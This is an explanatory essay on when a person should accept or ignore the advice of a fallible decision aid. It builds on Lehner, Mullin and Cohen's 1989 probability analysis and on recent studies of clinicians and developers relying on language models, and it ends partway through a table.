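# When to ignore a decision aid, and what this means for over-reliance on automated advice

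## Fallible advice and the choice to accept or ignore it

A decision aid is a system that recommends a decision to a person who makes the final choice. Examples include software that suggests a diagnosis to a doctor and a formula that a bank officer uses when deciding whether to grant a loan. Both the aid and the person are sometimes wrong. Researchers in probability, the psychology of judgment and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tried to establish when the person does better to follow the advice and when to ignore it.

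When a radiologist settles on one diagnosis and software recommends another, at least one of the two diagnoses is wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that put 101 American radiologists in roughly this position. They diagnosed 20 real patient cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a few sentences of history and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked alone, while the others also saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The model was right in 75% of the cases when it gave little or no explanation and in 80% when it set out its reasoning step by step, so a radiologist who always copied it would have misdiagnosed four or five of the 20 patients.

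Most radiologists did not copy the model's advice in every case. When the model was right, their final diagnosis matched its diagnosis in 75% to 94% of cases, depending on the format of the advice and how sound the explanation was. When it was wrong, radiologists who had seen the plain diagnosis still matched it in 25% to 31% of cases, and those who had seen a ranked list of five matched the first entry in 63% to 80%. A match does not prove that the radiologist followed the model, since people can make the same mistake unaided. Later models err less often than GPT-4, but users of any adviser that is sometimes wrong face the same choice between accepting and ignoring its advice.

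Users of a fallible decision aid can't rely on a simple habit to decide when to accept its advice and when to ignore it. A radiologist who always defers to the software repeats all its mistakes, and one who never changes an initial opinion when the software disagrees gets no benefit from it. Anything in between requires radiologists to judge whether the software or their own opinion is wrong in a given case, and that judgment may be poor.

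### What counts as a decision aid

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989) used "decision aid" broadly, to cover three lines of work that had developed more or less separately. Decision support systems came out of research on information systems and optimization; a typical one let a manager compare plans in a model of the business. Psychologists and mathematicians developed decision analysis, which produced aids that computed the option favoured by a user's probabilities and preferences. Artificial intelligence research contributed expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. All three kinds of aid make recommendations using a technique that the user would probably not apply alone.

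Decision aids are also all fallible, which Lehner and colleagues consider the main difference between them and most other information systems. They contrast decision aids with the automatic pilot, to which a good pilot will comfortably hand over control in fair weather. Nobody needs to deliberate over advice that is never wrong, and Lehner and colleagues call an infallible advisory system "almost a contradiction in terms".

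The line between advice and information is not sharp. A system that displays test results gives information, while one that names a disease gives advice. But an expert system may also display the chain of rules that led to its conclusion, which a user may find helpful even after rejecting the conclusion. Lehner and colleagues argue that such a partial analysis is also advice if it can be wrong, because the user again has to decide whether to believe it.

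Current language models fit the old description of a decision aid when a person makes the final decision, but not when they act without asking. The way advice is delivered is mostly what has changed. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a September 2026 study, a voice-based system suggested diagnoses while the physician was still gathering information, so the advice could arrive before the physician had formed an opinion to compare it with. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that language models' fluent, assured writing conveys more confidence than the output deserves. It calls this plausible, though none of the studies it found had tested it directly.

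### Three ways of ignoring advice

"Ignoring" an aid can mean never consulting it, or setting it aside for a known class of cases, as when a hospital tells staff to disregard a program's readings of children's scans because the program was developed on adults. It can also mean considering the advice in a single case and rejecting it.

Ways of ignoring a decision aid differ in the time, knowledge and judgment they require. Someone who never consults the aid loses any help it would have given, but spends no time on it. Ignoring it for a class of cases requires knowing in advance where it fails, but once the rule is in place, nobody has to exercise judgment at the bedside. Rejecting its advice case by case requires judgment every time. It also takes minutes, and Lehner and colleagues assume that a user who has weighed and rejected a recommendation must solve the problem in whatever time remains.

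Experiments do not always separate these acts. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in the use of AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% in the group whose recommendations had no planted errors. But only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The 76.1% is therefore an average that includes physicians who never looked at the recommendations and three cases in which the advice was sound. Reading a wrong recommendation probably reduced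 a physician's accuracy by more than the gap between the two groups suggests.

### Accuracy, acceptance and the two kinds of error

The aid's accuracy is the share of cases in which its advice is correct, so diagnostic software that gets 15 of 20 cases right has an accuracy of 75%. The user's unaided accuracy is the share of cases the user gets right without the aid. A radiologist who correctly diagnoses 13 of the same 20 cases alone has an unaided accuracy of 65%. The acceptance rate is the share of the aid's advice that the user accepts. If the radiologist accepts the software's diagnosis in 14 of the 20 cases, the acceptance rate is 70%, whether or not those 14 diagnoses are correct.

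Over-reliance usually means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, defines the terms this way. It also distinguishes reliance from trust, since researchers often confuse the two. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something an observer can count, and a person may have to rely on a system they distrust.

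*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) supplies real numbers for all of this. The AI's advice in that experiment was correct in 75% of trials. The results for participants who saw only its overall recommendation, scaled to 100 trials and rounded, look like this:

| | Participant followed the advice | Participant overrode the advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 51 | 24 | 75 |
| Advice wrong | 14 | 11 | 25 |

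The acceptance rate is 65%. Over-reliance, the share of wrong advice that was accepted, is 14 out of 25 (56%). Under-reliance, the share of correct advice that was rejected, is 24 out of 75 (32%). In another condition, where participants also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input data, under-reliance fell to 23% but over-reliance rose to 65%. These participants were mainly more willing to accept advice and hardly better at telling correct advice from wrong, so anyone who measured only under-reliance would have mistaken the change for an improvement in judgment.

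Over-reliance can also be much more severe. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The product did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the errors, so the figures show how people respond to advice attributed to a machine but provide little evidence of how often any real system misleads them.

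Researchers count the two errors in different ways. Many use what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. The judge often answers alone first. With this design, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when the user switches from a correct first answer to wrong advice, and under-reliance (which it calls "incorrect self-reliance") only when the user keeps a wrong first answer despite correct advice. This isolates the effect of the advice, because a user who would have made the aid's mistake anyway does not count as misled. The method cannot work when the advice comes before the user has an answer, as in the voice-based consultations.

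The choice of denominator matters even more. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with help from AI, reports an over-reliance rate of 1.7%. That figure can't be compared directly with the 56% above, which is a share of the wrong advice only. The 1.7% is a share of all cases where the humans were right at first, including those where the AI was right too.

Raees and Papangelis consider a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system and performs better as a result. They do not call this reliance appropriate, because the user is "merely complying with the system". In their view, good reliance means telling correct advice from wrong advice. Someone who cares about patients might answer that compliance is fine if more of them get the right diagnosis. In line with this answer, a stricter definition of over-reliance compares the user's acceptance rate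 with the rate that gives the best results.

The older terms misuse and disuse come from research on cockpits and control rooms. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions, and disuse as its neglect or underutilization, which they blamed mainly on false alarms. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. They also cite pilots who left an autopilot in control as it crashed an Airbus A320, so even the stock example of a machine people can simply trust is trustworthy only under certain conditions. Misuse and disuse usually describe how people treat a machine over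 a stretch of work, whereas experimenters count over-reliance and under-reliance for single pieces of advice.

Complementarity means that the user and the aid together are more accurate than either alone. If a doctor is right in 70% of cases and the software in 80%, a joint accuracy of 85% is complementary, but 77% is not, even though it is seven points better than the doctor alone. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning also improved without reaching complementarity. They beat the control group by 12.2 percentage points, but Spitzer and colleagues found that the model alone did better than any group of radiologists. In an earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that physicians with access to a language model reasoned no better than physicians without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points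 higher than the physicians without access.

### The 1989 paper and its target

That outcome would not have surprised Paul Lehner, Theresa Mullin and Marvin Cohen. Lehner taught at George Mason University in Virginia, and all three worked with the Decision Science Consortium, a firm in nearby Reston. They presented their paper at the fifth conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, in Windsor, Ontario, in August 1989. The bibliographic index rankdblp lists it under another title, "A Probability Analysis of the Usefulness of Decision Aids". *An approach to predicting the usefulness of a decision aid* (Lam and Lehner, 1992) proposes predicting how well a person and an aid will perform together from the person's strategy for using the aid. Cohen later developed training in critical thinking for tactical decision makers, which *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*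 (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes.

Few people doubted that a computer can help by supplying relevant information. Builders of decision support systems, decision-analytic aids and expert systems commonly believed that it must help more if it also gives good advice based on its own analysis. Lehner and colleagues called this the added-value assumption and challenged it. They thought it might be more reasonable to presume that automatic advice adds little unless designers take special measures.

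Their doubt was consistent with the evidence at the time. In tests, some aids had improved performance, some had made little difference and some had made it worse. Most evaluators had tested each aid as a whole, so even a good result did not show that the advice had helped anyone to decide. Users might have benefited from the information on the screen, or they might have accepted every recommendation, in which case the aid had in effect made the decisions.

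Lehner and colleagues challenged the assumption with a short probability calculation, not an experiment of their own. They claimed that the calculation got the direction of the effects right, but not that it realistically modeled every subtlety of how a user and an aid interact. It implies that a user who decides case by case whether to accept good advice can do worse than one who always accepts it, or even one who never looks at it, unless the user deciding case by case can tell when they or the aid are likely to be wrong.

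## How considering good advice can lower accuracy

Lehner and colleagues describe a hypothetical aid whose recommendations are correct in 70% of cases and a user who is correct in 60% when working alone. Because the user knows that the aid makes mistakes, they consider each recommendation before deciding, and they accept half of them. When they reject one, they have to solve the problem themselves in the remaining time, and the hurry lowers their accuracy to 40%.

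Out of 100 cases, this user accepts 50 recommendations, 35 of which are correct, and solves 20 of the other 50 cases correctly. Their total is 55 correct answers, while a user who never turns the aid on gets 60 and one who copies every recommendation gets 70.

The general formula uses *a* for the aid's accuracy, *q* for the acceptance rate and *r* for accuracy after rejection, meaning the share of cases the user gets right after considering the advice and turning it down:

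aided accuracy = *q*·*a* + (1 − *q*)·*r*

With the numbers above, this is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. The user should compare this result with their unaided accuracy, *u*, which is 0.6 and does not appear in the formula.

The formula applies to a user who rejects correct and wrong advice equally often. A user who can tell them apart does better, and calculating their accuracy requires a longer formula. In the example, the user rejected 50 recommendations, 35 of which were correct, and replaced them with their own answers, only 20 of which were correct.

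### Why the best policy is an extreme

The formula can also be written as *r* + *q*·(*a* − *r*). A user who considers all the advice and accepts none of it has accuracy *r*, and each extra piece of advice accepted changes accuracy by the same amount. In the example, each additional percentage point of acceptance adds 0.3 percentage points of accuracy, which takes it from 0.4 when the user accepts nothing to 0.7 when the user accepts everything. Because accuracy changes linearly with the acceptance rate, it is always highest at one of these two extremes.

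When the aid is more accurate than the user is after rejecting its advice, the best acceptance rate is therefore 100%. When it is less accurate, the best rate is zero, and a user who will reject everything might as well not look at the advice, unless looking improves their own work. Someone who never consults the aid is not on the line, because they lose no time and keep their full unaided accuracy. The choice of policy then depends on whether *a* or *u* is larger, and accepting only some of the advice is never best.

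A user may still want to know how much advice they must accept to do at least as well as they would alone. Setting aided accuracy equal to *u* gives the break-even acceptance rate:

*q* = (*u* − *r*) / (*a* − *r*)

Here the break-even acceptance rate is 0.2 divided by 0.3, or two thirds. A user who accepts less than two thirds of the advice would have done better without the aid, even though the aid is ten percentage points more accurate than they are. If the aid were right in only 55% of cases, the formula would give a rate above 100%, so even accepting all of the advice would not make up for the accuracy lost by spending time considering it.

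A more accurate aid lowers the break-even rate. With an aid that is right in 90% of cases, the rate falls to 40%, so a user who accepts half the advice now benefits from the aid and reaches 65% accuracy. But that is 25 points below the aid's own accuracy, compared with 15 points in the original example. As aids improve, considering advice case by case becomes less likely to make users less accurate than they were alone, but they lose more accuracy by not always following the aid.

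Some users might accept 70% of an aid's recommendations because the aid is right 70% of the time. Their accuracy would then be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61, which is one percentage point higher than their unaided accuracy but nine points lower than if they always followed the aid. Users can't tell from an overall error rate which recommendations are wrong, so each of the 30 they reject in every 100 still has a 70% chance of being correct.

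Lehner and colleagues count every solution as either correct or incorrect, but they expect much the same result when solutions vary in quality. That seems right as long as the user adopts either the aid's solution or their own, because average quality is then a weighted average of the two, just as accuracy is. The result does not carry over to numerical estimates, because a user can average their own estimate with the aid's.

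### Objections to the calculation

This loss would not arise if users accepted all the advice of an aid they knew was right more often than they were. Lehner and colleagues thought decision makers were unlikely to hand over responsibility to a fallible algorithm, even one they knew had a better record. They cited a 1979 paper by the psychologist Robyn Dawes on simple formulas for making decisions.

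Some evidence supports this reply. In the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment, participants followed correct advice in about 51 trials out of 100 and overrode wrong advice in about 11, so their final answers were correct in at most about 62 trials. Copying the advice every time would have given 75 correct answers. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which programmers rejected advice even more often, turning down about 70% of the suggestions they saw from GitHub Copilot, a tool that proposes code as they type. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the suggestions may have been worse than what the programmers would have written themselves.

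Other users defer a great deal, like the radiologists who followed planted errors in mammogram ratings. How much people accept clearly varies with the setting, so the objection is too sweeping as a prediction about all users. Even if it were correct, it would not justify using the system as a decision aid, because if users accept every recommendation, the person who formally makes the final choice adds nothing to its accuracy.

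Another objection is that users can learn from advice they reject. An expert system that reaches the wrong diagnosis may still have identified a symptom the doctor missed. In the formula, this learning raises *r*. Lehner and colleagues reply that some aids may have such benefits, but that there is no reason to assume most do. They add that a designer could supply the same information without a recommendation, so the benefit should not count in favor of the advice itself.

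This is a fair point about the burden of proof. The argument about credit is useful to a designer deciding whether to build the part of the system that makes recommendations, but much less useful to a doctor who already has the finished product and is deciding whether to use it. The doctor needs to know the size of the effect on *r*. In the example, if *r* rose from 0.4 to 0.5, a user who accepts half the advice would be as accurate as one working alone. If *r* rose above 0.7, the best policy would be to study every recommendation and accept none of them. This amounts to what Lehner and colleagues themselves suggest, which is to use the aid as a source of information and ignore its advice. Doing so was probably easier with the expert systems of 1989 than with a language model, which tends to give facts, reasoning and recommendation in the same few paragraphs.

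Lehner and colleagues apply the same formula even if a designer responds by removing the recommendation and showing only a partial analysis, such as the likely causes of one symptom. They count a partial analysis as advice too if it can be wrong.

The formula does apply to partial analyses, but with different numbers, and the reply leaves out how different they might be. Checking a whole diagnosis takes many minutes, but checking a single inference may take only seconds, and then *r* hardly falls below *u*. A mistake in one small step may also be easier to see. So the reply shows that partial analyses can reduce accuracy in the same way as complete recommendations, but gives no reason to think they usually will.

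### The cost of considering advice

The most surprising part of the result, that a better aid can leave its user worse off than no aid, depends on *r* being lower than *u*. Lehner and colleagues did not measure this, but picked 0.4 as an illustration.

Suppose that considering advice does not reduce the user's own accuracy, so that after rejecting advice they are right in 60% of cases, just as they are alone. Accepting half the advice then gives an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65. Accuracy no longer falls below the unaided 60% at any acceptance rate, because it is always a weighted average of 0.6 and 0.7. Always accepting the advice is still five points more accurate than accepting half of it.

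The 15 points that the original user loses against copying the aid therefore have two causes. Five of them come from replacing the aid's answers with those of a less accurate person, which happens however much time that person has. The other ten come from the time spent considering advice that the user went on to reject. The effect of different values of *r*, with the aid still at 0.7 and the unaided user at 0.6, is as follows:

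| Accuracy after rejection (*r*) | Break-even acceptance rate | Accuracy if the user accepts 50% | Accuracy if the user accepts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The result in the bottom row can occur without time pressure. In the original example, a user who rejects a recommendation may work through the problem and still reach the aid's answer. That cannot happen on a yes-or-no question, where rejecting one answer means giving the other. If the user rejects advice at random, their answers in those cases are right only when the advice was wrong, which is 30% of the time. A user who accepts 70% of the advice because the aid is right 70% of the time therefore scores 58% on such questions, two points lower than when working alone.

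Lost time can cause the drop from *u* to *r* only when there is a deadline. An air-traffic controller who spends half a minute on a bad recommendation may have too little time left to think properly. A programmer with no fixed deadline can discard a bad suggestion and still do the job as accurately, but will finish later. Most of the available measurements are of cases like the programmer's.

### Measurements of time spent checking

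Programmers' tools record when a suggestion appears and what happens to it, so programming has produced unusually detailed figures. These show that a measurement can miss most of the checking if it leaves out what programmers do after accepting a suggestion. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), a study of people working with Copilot, found that programmers spent an average of 3.25 seconds verifying a suggestion when later checks were left out, and 15.21 seconds when they were included. The median rose from about 2 seconds to 6.5, so a minority of long checks accounts for much of the average.

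This finding complicates the original calculation, in which users lose something only when they reject advice. Programmers often keep checking code after they accept it. They would get the full benefit of always accepting only if they stopped checking, and few people would do that with code they are responsible for.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how access to AI affected the time developers took to complete whole tasks. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly all of the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Anthropic's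 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the assistant's code. They often spent time reading, testing or modifying code before rejecting it, and one reported wasting at least an hour on an AI solution before reverting every change and starting again by hand. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and all said they had to modify it. In the screen recordings that the researchers could analyse, developers working with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

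Access to AI lengthened the developers' work even though they were free to stop using the assistant. They did not notice that it was slowing them down. Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues suggest that this optimism led the developers to use the assistant too much. They seem to have lost time by repeatedly consulting an aid that often did not help them, whereas the hypothetical user of 1989 loses accuracy by rejecting too many recommendations from a superior aid.

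Checking explained only part of the slowdown. The researchers found evidence for five causes, including the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them, but called this part of their analysis speculative. The slowdown was greater on kinds of task the developers already knew well. That fits the break-even formula, in which advice has a larger loss to make up for when unaided accuracy is higher. The trial did not measure *r*, though. All the finished code had to meet the projects' usual standards, so the harm showed up as extra time.

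### What later studies found

In earlier randomised trials, by contrast, developers completed tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026). The trials with the smallest and largest gains used set exercises. In the one with the largest gain, developers wrote a very basic web server, which has little in common with maintaining a million lines of familiar code.

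METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) regard these estimates as unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI helped most, and the true saving was probably larger than the estimates.

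The 19% slowdown still holds for early-2025 tools used by experts who knew their projects very well, but it no longer describes what AI does for developers. By early 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding up its participants more than it had a year before. Models have improved a good deal since then, though nobody has a reliable estimate of the gain in speed.

Much of the newer evidence consists of estimates. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly developers had judged their own speed in the first trial. In February, METR (2026) published an analysis of 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which estimated time savings of roughly 1.5 to 13 times for seven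 METR employees. The author treats these estimates as a soft upper limit and believes the true effect on productivity is substantially lower.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) again uses random assignment. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Because everyone had an AI model, the experiment doesn't estimate how much time either model saves compared with working alone.

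Checking still takes work, even if the balance is now favourable. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, observe that for many engineers programming now means telling a coding agent what to do, checking the result and sending it back for corrections. They followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks. In a week when an engineer used the agents twice as much as usual, measured in the units of text for which providers charge, the engineer recorded only about 10% more code changes. The usage records do not show whether the remaining use was overhead or useful work that never ends up as code, such as analysis and planning.

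Someone other than the person who asked for the advice often does part of the checking. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, describes review as the next bottleneck now that AI produces code so quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, find that large gains in writing code shrink before the software reaches users, and attribute this to the human work still needed along the way. They estimate that AI is a poor substitute for this work, so producing more code does little to make up for a shortage of people to handle it. A study that timed only the first developer would miss the time other people spend on this work.

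*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a systematic review, concludes that AI coding assistants can support productivity but that the evidence doesn't support a simple conclusion across settings. The review counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, and a typical study used five of them. With so little agreement on what to measure, an average of the published results would mean very little.

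### Other ways of using an aid

Besides accepting or rejecting suggestions, the developers in these studies rephrased requests, edited the output, and sometimes gave up and wrote the code themselves. A formula with a single acceptance rate cannot represent all of these behaviors. In 1992 Lam and Lehner proposed deriving the formula from the user's strategy, an approach that came out of research on team decision making. On this view, the 1989 formula applies to one strategy, in which the user considers all the advice and accepts a fixed share of it, whether or not it is correct.

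The same procedure works for time. Suppose a developer asks an assistant for code, checks it, cleans it up if it is usable and otherwise writes the code by hand. Writing it by hand takes 60 minutes and cleaning up a usable draft takes 15, so each accepted draft saves 45 minutes before counting prompting, waiting and checking. If the developer accepts 44% of drafts, the average saving per request is 0.44 × 45, or about 20 minutes, so asking the assistant is worthwhile only if those three steps together take less than that. If a more reliable assistant raises the acceptance rate to 80%, the limit rises to 36 minutes.

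## How well a user must tell right advice from wrong

For a user who can tell correct advice from wrong to some degree, Lehner and colleagues have a second equation, which replaces the single acceptance rate with two. With *h* for the share of correct advice the user accepts and *f* for the share of wrong advice the user accepts, it reads:

aided accuracy = *h*·*a* + *r*·[(1 − *h*)·*a* + (1 − *f*)·(1 − *a*)]

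The first term counts the correct advice that the user accepts. The square brackets contain the advice the user rejects, both correct and wrong. In those cases the user falls back on their own answer, which is right with probability *r*. Wrong advice that the user accepts adds nothing. The equation assumes that the user's errors are independent of the aid's, so the user's own answer is right equally often whether the rejected advice was correct or wrong. This assumption is doubtful when user and aid work from the same evidence.

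Researchers call the ability to accept correct advice more often than wrong advice discrimination.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the aid is still right in 70% of cases and the user is still right in 40% of the cases where they reject its advice, but the user now accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice. Out of 100 cases, the user accepts 49 correct recommendations. They reject 42, of which 21 were correct and 21 wrong, and solve about 17 of those cases themselves. Their overall accuracy is 66%.

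Lehner and colleagues describe this as a moderate improvement that more than makes up for the effort of considering advice. That is true compared with the user's 60% when working alone, but copying the aid every time would give 70%. This user therefore has good reason to use the aid and accept its recommendations without deliberating.

Part of the gain over the original 0.55 has nothing to do with discrimination. The user now accepts 58% of all advice instead of 50%, and with a good aid that helps by itself. Rearranging the equation separates the two effects:

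aided accuracy = *r* + *q*·(*a* − *r*) + *a*·(1 − *a*)·(*h* − *f*)

The first two terms are the formula for a user who can't tell right advice from wrong, and the last term is what the ability to do so adds. Here it adds 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 8.4 percentage points, and the higher acceptance rate adds another 2.4 points.

In the second example, the aid is right in only 55% of cases, while the user working alone is right in 60%. The user accepts 90% of the aid's correct advice and 10% of its wrong advice. With *r* still at 0.4, the pair's accuracy is 0.68. This is complementarity, since the pair is more accurate than either alone. The pair also does better than the 0.66 in the first example, although the aid there was 15 points more accurate. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this an inversion scenario, in which a less accurate aid gives the better joint result because its user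 can tell more easily when it is wrong.

If the errors of the 70% aid and the 60% user are independent, at least one of them is right in 88% of cases. Lehner and colleagues give this figure as the pair's potential. A user who loses time on each rejected recommendation can't reach it, even with perfect discrimination. With *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, the second equation gives 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 82%.

### The rejection ratio

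The second equation also shows exactly how much discrimination a user needs before their judgment improves on the aid. Rejecting wrong advice gains a correct answer with probability *r*. Rejecting correct advice loses one with probability 1 − *r*. The user beats a policy of always accepting when the gains are larger than the losses:

*r*·(1 − *f*)·(1 − *a*) > (1 − *r*)·(1 − *h*)·*a*

Dividing both sides puts everything about the user's judgment of the advice on the left:

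(1 − *f*) / (1 − *h*) > odds(*a*) / odds(*r*), where odds(*x*) = *x* / (1 − *x*)

The left side is the rejection ratio, or how many times more likely the user is to reject wrong advice than correct advice. The right side is the threshold this ratio must exceed. In the first example, the aid's odds of being right are 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33, and the user's are 0.4 to 0.6, or 0.67, so the threshold is 3.5. The user rejects 70% of wrong advice and 30% of correct advice, so the rejection ratio is 2.33, below the threshold. In the second example, the threshold is 1.8 and the user's ratio is 9.

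On a yes-or-no question, where rejecting one answer means giving the other, the user's ratio has to exceed only odds(*a*). If the aid is right 70% of the time, odds(*a*) is 2.33, so the user in the first example would do exactly as well as the aid.

Catching a large share of the aid's errors is neither necessary nor sufficient for a user to do better than the aid. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts flagged only 44% of the errors that researchers had planted, but they objected to only 10% of the correct ratings, a ratio of 4.4. A user with those rates and the 70% aid would score 71%, one point above the aid. The user in the first example catches 70% of the errors but scores four points below the aid.

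That user could do better without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they want before they act. Suppose the user's impression of how wrong each recommendation looks follows one bell curve for correct advice and another for wrong advice. Accepting 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice then implies that the curves lie about one standard deviation apart. The user does best by rejecting only advice that looks very wrong, which means accepting about 96% of the correct advice and 75% of the wrong. They now reject roughly one recommendation in ten instead of four in ten, their rejection ratio rises to almost 6, and their accuracy rises from 66% to 71%.

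So the user in the first example seems to reject advice too readily more than judge it badly. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reach a similar conclusion with a version of the equation for people who answer before they see the advice. They assume that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with, so *h* and *f* apply only to disagreements. For such a person to do better than the AI, the same inequality must hold, with unaided accuracy in place of *r*. When the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting advice more readily improves the result. In the ten datasets they analysed, people's rejection ratio in disagreements was about 1.2, but they needed about 1.6 to do better than the AI.

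### Deciding a single case

The inequality describes a user's record over many cases. In a single case, a user should ignore the advice when their own answer is more likely to be right, given everything known about that case.

The two forms are consistent. Before looking closely, the user in the first example should give any recommendation a 70% chance of being correct. Of the 42 recommendations that looked bad enough to reject, 21 were correct, so a bad impression should lower that chance to 50%. The impression was informative, but the advice was still more likely to be correct than the user's own answer, which had a 40% chance. Each rejection therefore lost a tenth of a correct answer on average, and the 42 rejections together account for the four-point gap between the user and the aid.

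Evidence against the advice can come from the aid itself. Li and Steyvers analyse an ideal user who sees how confident the aid is in each answer and knows how often it is right at each level of confidence. This user keeps their own answer when the aid's confidence falls below a switch point, the level at which the aid is as likely to be right as the user. The switch point depends on the difference between the user's log-odds and the aid's, which is the negative logarithm of the same bar. Their expression for the ideal user's accuracy is the second equation, with *h* and *f* calculated from how well the aid's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

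In other cases the user's own confidence varies, but the aid doesn't display a confidence level for its advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives a cutoff for this situation: a worker should follow the AI whenever their confidence in their own answer is below the AI's accuracy. The cutoff falls if the worker's evaluator can see them relying on the AI and holds it against them. If the AI is right in 80% of cases and the penalty is equivalent to ten percentage points of accuracy, the cutoff falls to 70%, so a worker who is 75% sure will keep their own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right. A worker who judges the advice correctly can therefore still have good reason to reject it because of how their employer evaluates them.

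Comparing one's own confidence with the aid's accuracy can mislead, because a disagreement is itself evidence that one is wrong. Suppose a doctor is 95% sure of each of 100 diagnoses and is right about 95 of them, so the stated confidence is correct on average. Software disagrees with eight of the diagnoses, including all five that are wrong, and gives the right diagnosis in those five cases. The software is then right in five of the eight disagreements and the doctor in three, so the doctor should give way whenever the two disagree, despite being 95% sure every time.

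Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove a general result of this kind for yes-or-no questions. It covers any fixed rule that turns several parties' probabilities into an answer, when each party's probabilities are accurate on average. Unless the rule in effect always defers to the same party, it does worse in some situations than the least accurate party. Averaging the probabilities and trusting whoever is more confident are both rules of this type. The theorem doesn't show how common such failures are, and it doesn't apply where people know that the parties' errors are independent, as the rejection-ratio condition assumes, or have learned from past cases how those errors are related.

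The theorem allows one exception, for a party that is certain and must be right because its probabilities are accurate. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. The bell-curve calculation also supports rejecting advice rarely, and only on strong evidence, when the aid is better than the user.

### How better aids raise the bar

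An aid's odds of being right climb steeply as its accuracy approaches 100%. The bar climbs with them, while the number of errors left to catch shrinks:

| Aid's accuracy (*a*) | Rejection ratio needed if *r* = 0.4 | Rejection ratio needed if *r* = 0.6 | Largest possible gain over the aid if *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 18 points |
| 0.80 | 6 | 2.7 | 12 points |
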